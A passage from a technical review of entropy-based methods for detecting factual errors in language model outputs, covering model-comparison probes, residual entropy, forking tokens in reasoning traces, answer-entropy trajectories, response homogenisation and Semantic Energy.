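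The probes partly carried over to other kinds of text. The LLaMA 7B probes, trained only on Wikipedia, had AUROCs of 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum and about 0.80 on both code and European Parliament speeches. The Pythia probe dropped to 0.67 on code. The LLaMA results suggest that the probes detect more than Wikipedia's style.

The task was easier than the one a monitor would face. Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens for which the large model's entropy was neither close to zero nor in the small model's band. When they included those tokens, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75%. They also balanced the two labels, which are not balanced in real text. Most importantly, the AUROC measures how well a probe predicts the large model's confidence, and they did not test whether tokens labelled epistemic were more often wrong.

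### Repeating a candidate in the prompt

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs neither a large model nor any training. It relies on the idea that a model lacking a fact will accept a hint, while a model with many good options will not. The test works as follows:

1. Take the model's most likely next tokens for a prompt.
2. For each candidate, build a new text with the prompt and the candidate, then a marker that starts a new document, then the prompt again.
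3. Compute the entropy of the next token in each new text and keep the lowest value. A low value suggests ignorance.

Suppose a model is given a document that says "Vänern is the largest lake in Finland" and then has to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in". If it hasn't learned the answer, it may now give "Finland" a high probability. If the prompt is just "Vänern is", which has many good continuations, seeing one of them in an earlier document should do little to lower the probability of the others.

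The researchers first tested the idea on a small model trained on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and others with a new random answer each time. When given a hint, the model copied it for questions with a fixed answer, even if the hint was wrong, and ignored it for questions with random answers.

The test did less well on real text, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for plain entropy. Without the marker between documents, it did no better than entropy. It failed on Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. The test also requires an extra run of the model for each candidate, which makes it a poor choice for checking every token of a long answer.

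### Extrapolating to an infinitely large model

Even a very large model lacks some facts. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, therefore estimate the entropy that an infinitely large model would have. They measure how entropy falls across models of different sizes from one family, and fit a curve for each context $c$:

$$e_c(s) = z_c + \sum_{k} \frac{b_k}{x^k}, \qquad k = \tfrac{1}{2}, 1, 2, \dots, K, \qquad x = \max\big(1,\; q\,(s-g)\big)$$

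Here $s$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters, $x$ is a rescaled version of it, and $K$, the highest power, is usually 10. Chang and colleagues fit $z_c$, $b_k$, $q$ and $g$ for each context and keep them non-negative, so the curve can never rise. As the model grows, the fractions shrink towards zero and only $z_c$ remains, which Chang and colleagues treat as harmless. The excess over $z_c$ for the largest real model, $s_N$, is the residual entropy, their measure of the risk of a false statement:

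$$d_c = e_c(s_N) - z_c$$

An invented example with a single fraction, $e = z + b/x$, shows how this changes the ranking:

| Rescaled size $x$ | Entropy before a screenwriter's name | Entropy at the start of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 4 (largest real model) | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Infinite | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| **Residual for the largest model** | **0.50** | **0.05** |

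The largest model has more entropy at the start of the sentence, but ten times as much residual entropy before the name.

Running a family of models at every token would be slow, and the measurements are noisy. Chang and colleagues instead trained a model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve from the preceding text. They used its predictions to adjust top-p sampling, which picks the next token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Their threshold is $e^{-d_c/T}$, where $T$ controls how strongly $d_c$ lowers the threshold. With $T=1$, the threshold would be 0.61 before the screenwriter's name and 0.95 at the start of the sentence.

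At equal diversity, Pythia 6.9B wrote more factual text with this method than with ordinary top-p sampling or other methods that set a threshold. The method did worse when the researchers left out $z_c$ and used predicted entropy alone, so the extrapolation helped. In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, judges preferred the new method overall in 29.5% of comparisons and top-p sampling in 17%. On factuality alone, they preferred the new method in 26% and top-p sampling in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

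Residual entropy was less useful for detecting errors. Chang and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections of true and false text and averaged several measures of accuracy. Adding residual entropy to perplexity raised the average from 0.444 to 0.454. Adding residual entropy and $z_c$ to six features from a large and a small model raised the average from 0.511 to 0.527.

The small gains make sense given how little such a small model can learn. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn how many screenwriters each film has. It can still learn that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low where a name belongs. For instance, it gave a high risk to "New" at the start of a name. A monitor that used its predictions would therefore tend to assign high risk to names in general, including correct ones, much as Focus does.

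### When the larger model is unsure too

Both approaches treat the entropy that remains in a better model as harmless. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this assumption. Their "aleatoric-like" label covers both sentence openings and facts that neither model has learned.

Suppose a small model has high entropy at 100 positions, of which 60 are harmless choices and 40 require facts it lacks. If the large model has learned 25 of those facts, the comparison flags 25 positions and clears 75. All 25 flags are correct, but the monitor misses the other 15 positions where the small model lacks the fact. These facts are likely to be the more obscure ones, which users may also find hardest to check. The comparison cannot be used on the largest model available, because there is no larger model to compare it with.

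Extrapolation is meant to fill that gap, but adding parameters does not supply facts missing from the training data. If every model in a family has equally high entropy over an obscure birthplace, the curve is flat and the residual is close to zero, as it is at the start of a sentence. Chang and colleagues concede that even an infinitely large model might not produce the ideal distribution, partly because its training data would be limited.

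Entropy doesn't always fall as models improve, either. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two small reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. The larger model was 10.9 percentage points more accurate but had higher entropy on all four sets. The two models come from different families, so this does not contradict the trend that Chang and colleagues found within one family. It does mean that a monitor should not treat differences in entropy between unrelated models as a measure of ignorance.

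The opposite mistake is also possible, because a large model can be sure when several continuations are good. If GPT-4.1 served as the reference for a coin flip, a small model that gave heads and tails equal probability would look ignorant, although its distribution is correct. A large model may also predict an arbitrary phrase with certainty because it has memorised the passage, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish this from knowledge of a fact.

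They tried to check their labels with prompts built from a database of facts. A prompt asking who wrote a book should have one answer, while a prompt asking for a book by a given author should have several. They could not write a varied enough set of prompts or get the models to answer as intended, so the labels remain untested against known answers. Until someone tests them, a larger model's confidence is a reasonable ground for looking more closely at a token the small model is uncertain about, but the larger model's uncertainty is not a good reason to treat that token as harmless.

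## Are high-entropy connectives in a reasoning trace noise or decisions?

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a trace before they give a final answer. Traces contain many words such as "so", "wait" and "however", and the model often spreads its probability across several of them when choosing the next word. If "so" and "thus" would lead to the same next step, this uncertainty is harmless and a monitor should ignore it. But a monitor would miss a warning if it ignored a choice between "so", which would continue a calculation, and "wait", which would start a check that changes the answer.

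### The forking-token experiments

The main evidence that these connectives are decisions comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. The paper measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while working through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because different choices may lead the reasoning down different paths.

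They then used these tokens in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Normally every token contributes to the update. The researchers let only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch contribute, and measured average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

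| Model | Training on all tokens | Training on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The 8B model performed substantially worse when trained on the other 80% of tokens instead. This is consistent with a test without training, in which lowering the sampling temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it everywhere else.

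These results show that a model learns mostly from its high-entropy tokens, but not that connectives are responsible, because the researchers selected tokens by entropy and not by type of word. The cut-off was also low enough that a 60/40 choice between "so" and "thus", which has an entropy of 0.673 nats, would count as a fork.

Other ways of finding forks identify different tokens. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) again lists "since", "therefore" and "thus" among the high-entropy tokens. But *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to decide where to branch, found that the most common forking tokens on AIME problems were variables, digits and operators.

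*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to a trace's total entropy, and that a trace's average entropy roughly reflects how many transition words it contains. A monitor that averages entropy over a trace may therefore give a high score to a model just because it often stops to check its work.

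### How many forks are plans?

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies planning tokens by function instead of entropy. Wang and colleagues grouped phrases of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions, on the theory that planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach" recur across many problems. They counted every token in those phrases as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. They attribute many of the other high-entropy tokens to variations in phrasing or calculation that leave the plan unchanged.

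The low figure partly reflects how rare planning tokens are. If they made up 4% of a trace and 60% of them fell in the top 30% by entropy, they would be 8% of that top group, twice their share of the whole trace. The phrase list is also designed for precision over completeness, and a lone "wait" would not be on it. Even so, the true share would have to be several times higher before a monitor could treat a typical forking token as a sign of a change of plan.

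The rare planning tokens seem to matter for accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave them extra weight in reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.1% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training. In a test on another model, rewarding high entropy at every token did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Substituting a token and continuing

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) point out in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that entropy alone can't distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice that changes the course of the reasoning. Their task was to judge whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact, such as a count of treasury shares that appears in both a table and a paragraph. At one point in a trace, a model might give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", which makes the entropy high even though the choice is unlikely to affect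 the verdict.

Their remedy is to try the alternatives and see what happens:

1. Take the $k$ positions with the highest entropy in the response.
2. At each position, replace the written token with each of the $m$ most likely alternatives.
3. Have the model write $n$ continuations from each altered text.
4. For each alternative $j$, calculate the share $\rho_j$ of continuations whose final answer differs from the original one.

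A position is a fork if at least one alternative changes the answer often enough:

$$\max_j \rho_j > \alpha .$$

Which tokens passed this test depended on how the model was trained. In a Qwen3-8B model trained first on human-written explanations and then with reinforcement learning, common forks included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income", which bear directly on whether two numbers match. In models trained by two other methods, the forks were more often words like "but", "if", "because" and "possible". Connectives can therefore pass a test based on consequences, at least in some models.

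However, the test as Pang and colleagues describe it lacks a control. Sampling is random, so the final answer can change even without replacing a token. Suppose a model continuing from its original wording answers "same fact" 70% of the time and "different facts" 30% of the time. If the original response said "same fact", a harmless synonym would also lead to a different answer in about 30% of continuations. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the synonym would count as a fork. Taking the maximum over several alternatives makes such mistakes more likely.

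A monitor could correct for this by also generating continuations from the original token and subtracting the rate at which they change the answer. The synonym's score would then be about zero. The procedure would still take a lot of compute, since testing three alternatives at ten positions with ten continuations each requires 300 continuations per response, plus those from the original token.

### Separating scaffold from content

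*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) splits the entropy at each position without generating any new text. It counts 71 connectives, plus formatting tokens, as scaffold and every other token as content. It then separates the uncertainty about three choices: whether the next token is scaffold or content, which scaffold token it is if scaffold, and which content token it is if content.

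Let $s$ be the total probability of the scaffold tokens, and let $H^S$ and $H^C$ be the entropies within the scaffold group and the content group. The chain rule for entropy then gives

$$H = \underbrace{H_b(s)}_{\text{scaffold or content?}} + \underbrace{s\,H^S}_{\text{which scaffold?}} + \underbrace{(1-s)\,H^C}_{\text{which content?}},$$

where $H_b(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$.

Papamichalis and Ruane constructed two positions to show how far raw entropy can mislead. The first is at the boundary between two thoughts, where the model is equally likely to write scaffold or content. Its uncertainty over the scaffold is equivalent to a choice among five equally likely connectives, but there is little uncertainty about what the content would be. The second is in the middle of a calculation, where the model will almost certainly write content, but which content is uncertain.

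| Part of the entropy (nats) | Between thoughts | Mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or content? | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which scaffold? | 0.805 | 0.033 |
| Which content? | 0.042 | 1.316 |
| **Total, $H$** | **1.540** | **1.447** |
| Content entropy before weighting, $H^C$ | 0.083 | 1.343 |

The boundary has higher raw entropy than the middle of the calculation, but the content entropy in the middle of the calculation is 16 times as large as at the boundary. A monitor with a raw-entropy threshold of 1.5 nats would flag the harmless boundary and miss the uncertain calculation.

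To find out how common such positions are, the researchers took the 20% of positions with the highest raw entropy and counted those where the first two parts together exceeded the content part. They did this for models reading reference solutions to GSM8K problems and for models writing their own solutions:

| Models | Text | Share driven by scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | Reference solutions | 0–3% |
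| General, code and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | Reference solutions | 19–24% |
| Mathematics-trained and distilled Qwen2.5 | Reference solutions | 26–41% |
| General Qwen2.5, base and instruction-tuned | Their own solutions | 33–35% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | Their own solutions | 35–39% |

The distilled model, which learned from traces written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, had the highest figure, 41%. Its mathematics-trained parent had 28%, and the general model from which both descend had 21%. Training on reasoning traces may therefore increase the share of harmless entropy a monitor must handle. But these released models differ in more than one respect, all have at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only on mathematics.

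Even at 41% scaffold, most high-entropy positions are content. Removing scaffold would leave these in place, including many harmless ones, because "content" here means only that a token isn't on the scaffold list. "Began" and "started" are both content, so removing scaffold wouldn't filter out positions where the model is only choosing between synonyms.

The choice of content measure also matters, because $H^C$ can be high even when the model is very unlikely to write a content token next. If a model gives connectives 99% of the probability and spreads the last 1% evenly over ten numbers, $H^C$ is $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats, while the weighted version, $(1-s)H^C$, is only 0.02 nats.

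### When connectives steer the argument

Removing scaffold also assumes that the choice of connective doesn't matter. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example in which it determines the answer. A model first writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability. After "Wait" it always answers $a$, and after "So" it always answers $b$. The content part of the entropy is zero at both steps, because the model writes only scaffold at the first and has no choice at the second. Yet the two answers are equally likely, so the final answer has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of which a monitor that discards scaffold would miss.

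They therefore measured how much a connective reveals about the first content token after it. Let $p(w)$ be the probability of connective $w$ when the model writes scaffold, and let $q_w$ be the distribution of the first content token that follows $w$. The measure is

$$\kappa = H\Big(\sum_w p(w)\,q_w\Big) - \sum_w p(w)\,H(q_w),$$

the entropy of that content token when the connective is unknown, minus its average entropy when the connective is known. In the example with "Wait" and "So", $\kappa$ is 0.69 nats. In the distilled reasoning model it was 0.81 nats, which rules out the idea that connectives have no effect on what comes next.

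That figure doesn't measure how often connectives change the answer. The list of scaffold tokens leaves out ordinary function words, so the first token counted as content may be "I" after "wait" and "the" after "so". Two connectives could also be followed by very different words and still lead to the same answer.

Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, tested the effect on answers directly. Connectives made up only about 4% to 7% of the tokens in their traces but were two to six times as common among high-entropy tokens as in the text overall. The researchers replaced one token in each solution to a set of deduction problems and let the model continue:

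| Replacement | Correct solutions that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Connective with a random connective | 22.8% |
| Connective with one of the same type, such as "but" with "however" | 21.7% |
| Another high-entropy token with a random token | 13.0% |

On ZebraLogic, a harder set of logic puzzles, a random replacement connective spoiled 41.1% of correct solutions and repaired 16.2% of wrong ones.

These are large effects for a single word, but the second row makes them hard to interpret. If the logical meaning of the connective determined how the reasoning continued, replacing "but" with "however" should do much less harm than inserting a random connective. Park and Lei conclude that the positions themselves are fragile. Alternatively, the new word may often fit the sentence badly, or almost any change there may alter the later reasoning slightly, enough to make a solution that was only just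 correct fail.

Their repair data give more support to the idea that meaning matters. With Gemma 3 4B, replacing a causal word such as "therefore" with one that introduces an example repaired 38.6% of the wrong solutions in which they tried it. This was the most successful of several kinds of replacement, so the figure probably overstates the typical effect.

Neither experiment measures exactly what a monitor needs. Entropy describes a choice among words the model was likely to write, but Park and Lei took replacements from a fixed list, whether or not they were likely. Pang and colleagues' substitution test uses likely alternatives and would answer the question better if it had a control. Until someone runs that controlled test on a range of tasks, there is good reason to give connectives less weight in a monitor, but not to ignore them.

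### Shortening a trace by entropy

If high entropy marked the important parts of a trace, a model should be able to answer from those parts alone. Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They deleted part of each trace, gave the model what remained and asked it to answer immediately. Earlier studies had disagreed over whether to delete low-entropy or high-entropy text, and few had compared either choice with deleting text at random.

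Averaged over many degrees of shortening the reasoning trace, keeping the highest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones for every model, on both AIME problems and logic puzzles. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones in 10 of the 12 cases. Many of the differences were small.

When the researchers selected single tokens instead of sentences, keeping low-entropy tokens beat random selection, but only on mathematics. They attribute this to numbers, which tend to have low entropy because the context leaves few options. In another test, they kept only the number tokens but restored the internal states the model had computed for them while reading the full trace. With 10% to 20% of the tokens, the models almost matched their original accuracy on AIME problems. Low-entropy tokens that weren't numbers didn't give this benefit.

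A monitor that reads only forking tokens would therefore skip much of what determines the answer to a mathematics problem. If a model confidently writes a wrong digit, the connectives around it may show no sign of the error. These experiments undermine the argument that low-entropy tokens are safe to ignore because they merely carry out decisions made elsewhere. They don't show which tokens a monitor should flag, because a token can be important to the answer without being likely to be wrong.

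Separating scaffold from content beat raw surprisal in some of Papamichalis and Ruane's tests, but no way of scoring tokens beat keeping a random unbroken block of text once stated answers were removed. They shortened the distilled model's solutions to GSM8K problems by half. Accuracy was 75.5% with the full text, 52% when they scored only content, and 20% when they kept the tokens with the highest raw surprisal. But the model often stated its answer in the working, so some of the shortened texts contained the answer. After the researchers deleted those statements and the final sentence, accuracy was 41% with the full text, 12% with the content score and about 40% with a random unbroken half. The content score still clearly beat raw surprisal when they kept three-quarters of the text.

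### Entropy over the final answer

A monitor can measure how each step changes the likely final answer instead of classifying words. The choice between "so" and "thus" adds no uncertainty if both lead to the same answers. If "wait" leads to a different answer, the measurement shows that uncertainty whichever word the model writes.

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) divides a solution into steps and has the model complete the solution five times after each step. Zhao then computes the entropy of the five final answers from their counts, as in discrete semantic entropy. A solution passes Zhao's test if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

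The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B was right:

| Problems | Entropy never rose | Entropy rose at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from GSM8K | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| All 1,319 from GSM8K | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| 500 from MATH | 63.7% | 30.4% |

The total fall in entropy did not predict accuracy on the first 300 problems. A model can settle quickly on a wrong answer, which produces a large fall. The number of rises was more informative. On the full GSM8K set, accuracy was 86.4% after one rise and 72.3% after two.

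The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three repeat runs gave gaps of only 5 to 14 percentage points. Overall accuracy was 63% on the sample of 300 problems but about 90% on the full set it came from, so the two runs must have differed in more than the number of problems. With only five completions per step, measured entropy can also rise by chance. If a model would give the same answer 90% of the time after every step, all five completions would agree only 59% of the time, so measured entropy would vary between steps even though the model's actual uncertainty stayed the same.

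As an error monitor, the test has modest accuracy. In the sample of 300, it would have flagged 79 solutions, of which 42 were wrong, a precision of 53%. It would have missed the other 69 of the 111 errors because the entropy never rose. The test used roughly 1,500 tokens per question, while sampling three full solutions and taking a vote used about 830. When both methods answered the same 74% of questions, voting was slightly more accurate, at 70.6% compared with 68.8%. Unlike voting, the step-by-step test shows where in the solution the model became less sure.

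Another option is to average the token entropies within each step, which requires no extra completions. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports that this average generally falls further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. On harder problems, however, incorrect traces from two Qwen base models started with low entropy and then stayed flat or rose slightly. Averaging also brings back the original problem, since a step with many connectives will tend to score higher.

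Answer entropy has its own limitation, because it doesn't show which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives 12 a probability of 0.8 and 18 a probability of 0.2, and after the next step these figures are reversed. The entropy is 0.50 nats both times, although the most probable answer has changed. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked the probability of every answer through the traces of 16 models. They found that traces with similar entropy at each step could differ substantially in how the leading answer changed.

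A monitor that keeps the answers could distinguish some of the failures in their classification. In some, the correct answer leads at the start but loses its lead as the model goes on reasoning, while in others it never leads. A monitor that already has the completions can record the leading answer after each step without generating more, and flag solutions in which it changes late. This would catch some failures of the first kind, but it would not help when the model favours the same wrong answer throughout.

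## Which errors are missed once differences of wording are discounted?

A model can give the same wrong answer in ten different wordings. The semantic entropy of those answers is zero, the same as when the model consistently gives the correct answer. Such errors lower semantic entropy's AUROC, which Farquhar and colleagues report as 0.790.

### Confident misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested semantic entropy on it in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), using five samples per question. The AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for three other models. Wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones on average (0.115 vs. 0.060 nats), but the scores within each group varied by more than that difference.

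Cho and colleagues explain that models inherit misconceptions and state them confidently. If all five samples repeat a myth, their agreement shows only how settled the model's answer is, not whether it is true. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same weakness and also failed to separate right from wrong answers.

Other scores based on the model's output did little better. Token entropy had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.52, and P(True), obtained by asking the model whether an answer is true, ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. On three ordinary question sets, however, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to provoke confident errors, so semantic entropy's 0.58 is probably closer to a worst case than to its likely performance on everyday questions.

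### When every sample falls in one cluster

Training a model to be an assistant may make its answers to the same question more alike, an effect Liu (2026) calls response homogenisation in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and counted the questions where all ten answers fell into one cluster.

The share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster depended heavily on the clustering rule. It was 40% under Liu's main rule, which joins two answers if at least 40% of the distinct two-character sequences in the pair appear in both answers. Under a second rule, which compares vectors from a sentence encoder, it was 79%.

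When a question has one cluster, its semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC on such questions is 0.5 by construction. Token entropy, averaged over one answer, still had a weak signal. These are the AUROCs under the main rule:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.500 | 0.603 |
| Several clusters | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| All | 0.548 | 0.599 |

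Repeated answers can be correct. In one of Liu's examples, the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the ten answers all match the correct one, that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. A score of zero is right for that question, but ten answers repeating the same myth would also score zero.

Liu then compared base models with their tuned versions on the first 200 questions, again using the two-character rule:

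| Base model | Tuned version | One cluster, base | One cluster, tuned | Mean clusters, base | Mean clusters, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B Instruct | 1.0% | 28.5% | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 9.28 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.46 | 9.31 |

Zephyr and Tulu 3 both went through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, but their developers used different data and further steps. Two other tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B Instruct, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. The 28.5% rate, which comes from one model, is therefore a poor guide to tuned models in general.

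The clustering rules are the weakest part of the study. "He was born in 1932" and "He was born in 1923" share 15 of their 19 distinct two-character sequences, or 79%, so the main rule would put them in the same cluster even though they contradict each other. For some questions, answers grouped into a single cluster may therefore contain the disagreement that semantic entropy is supposed to measure.

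The encoder rule's results also depend heavily on the similarity cut-off and the choice of encoder. When Liu raised the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.95 on 200 questions, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 95.5% to 18%. For Mistral 7B Instruct's answers to the first 50 questions, the share was 78% with one encoder and 92% with another. Liu takes this as confirmation, but the two encoders' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated, so one encoder's result for a particular question does little to support the other's.

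With entailment models, 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had one cluster, against 28.5% under the two-character rule. The entailment figures are probably too low, because these models often separate equivalent answers that differ in detail. When Liu raised the cap on answer length from the main experiment's 40 tokens to 200 for 50 questions, the one-cluster share under the two-character rule also fell, from 32% to 8%. Longer answers overlap less in wording even when they agree.

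The AUROCs, unlike the collapse rates, depend on which answers are correct. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters graded the answers, and in a check its grades agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77% of the clear cases. All the models Liu tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so the collapse rates could be quite different for the largest assistants.

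### The signal left in the wording

If all the answers have the same meaning, the between-group term of the chain rule is zero, and any remaining entropy is in the within-group term, which a wording filter discards. If that shared answer is wrong, the token entropy that causes false alarms may be the only sign of the error left in the output probabilities. Removing comment tokens from programs slightly lowered the AUROC, possibly because it discarded some useful signal in the same way.

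Liu suggests that preference training narrows the range of answers but cannot remove a model's uncertainty at each token without harming the text. The figures for Zephyr do not support this explanation well, because mean token entropy fell by 34% between the base model and the final version, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while the mean number of clusters fell by only 14%.

It is also uncertain how well token entropy predicts errors. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, adding it to answer length did not significantly improve the prediction. For Qwen3-14B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599 in the main comparison but 0.490 in another of Liu's experiments. Cho and colleagues found values close to 0.5 for all four of their models. Token entropy did better on GSM8K mathematics problems, at 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849, and adding entropy barely improved that result.

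Going back to raw token entropy would therefore add many false alarms about wording for only a small chance of catching repeated errors. The newer methods are designed to get more information from the same samples.

### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use information that probabilities leave out. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token $v$ an unnormalised score, called a logit and written $z_v$. The probabilities are

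$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the two likely tokens have logits of 20 and 17 at one position, and 10 and 7 at another. Both positions have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and an entropy of 0.19 nats. Ma and colleagues argue that the higher logits may indicate that the model has had more training on similar text. They draw on earlier research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, in which familiar inputs produced higher logits.

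The method borrows its name from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. It treats minus the logit as a token's energy and works as follows:

1. Sample $n$ answers and group them by meaning, as for semantic entropy.
2. Average the energies of the tokens in each answer.
3. Add up these averages within a cluster and divide by $n$.

For a cluster $C$, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens $x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,T_i}$, the result is

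$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z(x_{i,t}).$$

This equals minus the cluster's share of the answers times their mean logit, so both disagreement and low logits raise the energy. In an invented example with ten answers per question:

| Answers | Mean logit | Semantic entropy | Energy of the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| All ten agree | 14 | 0 | −14 |
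| Eight agree, two give another answer | 20 | 0.50 | −16 |

Semantic entropy cannot distinguish between the first two questions. Semantic Energy assigns higher uncertainty to the second question than to either the first or the third, even though the answers to the third disagree.

Ma and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose answers all fell in one cluster, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5:

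| Model and question set | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one cluster | Wrong answers, one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

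Repeated errors are common enough to matter, and Semantic Energy detects some of them, but it would be a weak alarm by itself. At a threshold that passes 95% of the correct answers in the one-cluster group, it flags only 12% to 20% of the wrong ones, compared with 5% for flagging answers at random at the same false-alarm rate.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss does not fix the scale of the logits, which behave like energies only because of initialisation and regularisation. A threshold that suits one model may therefore not suit another. In addition, commercial interfaces that return probabilities generally don't return raw logits.

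The experiments don't show whether Semantic Energy beats token entropy on the same repeated answers, because semantic entropy was the main baseline. A position with logits of 20 and 17 has the same entropy as one with logits of 10 and 7 but a different energy, so Liu's claim that all scores derived from logits would rank questions with repeated answers in the same order cannot be right in general.

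### Pooling, gating and stacking

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, combine sampled answers with the token probabilities that some commercial interfaces do return. They compare four methods:

- TopK pools token scores over all the samples and does not use clusters.
- CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies the surprisal of the main answer by its average dissimilarity to the samples.
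- Gated uses a semantic score when there are at least two clusters. When there is only one, it switches to a classifier trained on token scores.
- Stacked trains one classifier on the token scores, the number of clusters and a semantic score, and uses it for every question.

For $n$ samples, the TopK score is

$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i + \operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell_1, \dots, \bar\ell_n),$$

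where $H_i$ is the mean token entropy of answer $i$, computed from the few most likely tokens, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the mean log-probability of the tokens it contains. The second term is high when the model is much surer of its wording in some samples than in others.

How a method combines the signals determines what it can detect. CoCoA multiplies the main answer's surprisal by its average dissimilarity to the samples. If these are 4 nats and 0.01, the product is 0.04, so the answer's agreement with the samples almost cancels the token signal. TopK keeps that signal, but its score also rises when a model is merely choosing between synonyms. Gated limits this problem by using token scores only when the clusters contain no information, but it then ranks the classifier's probabilities alongside semantic scores on a different scale. Gated and Stacked also need labelled examples from the task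 they will run on.

Pawar and colleagues tested these methods on seven tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the task, between 39% and 99% of the questions with wrong answers had a single cluster, so the problem is not confined to small open models. Of the 26 model-task combinations with usable results, Stacked was best or tied for best in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and purely semantic scores in one. Stacked was within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20. On every task, though, the best method's confidence interval overlapped at least one other method's.

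These are the AUROCs for GPT-5.4 on six of the tasks. Where a method has several versions, the figure is for the best one. The graded score measures how much the samples differ without sorting them into clusters.

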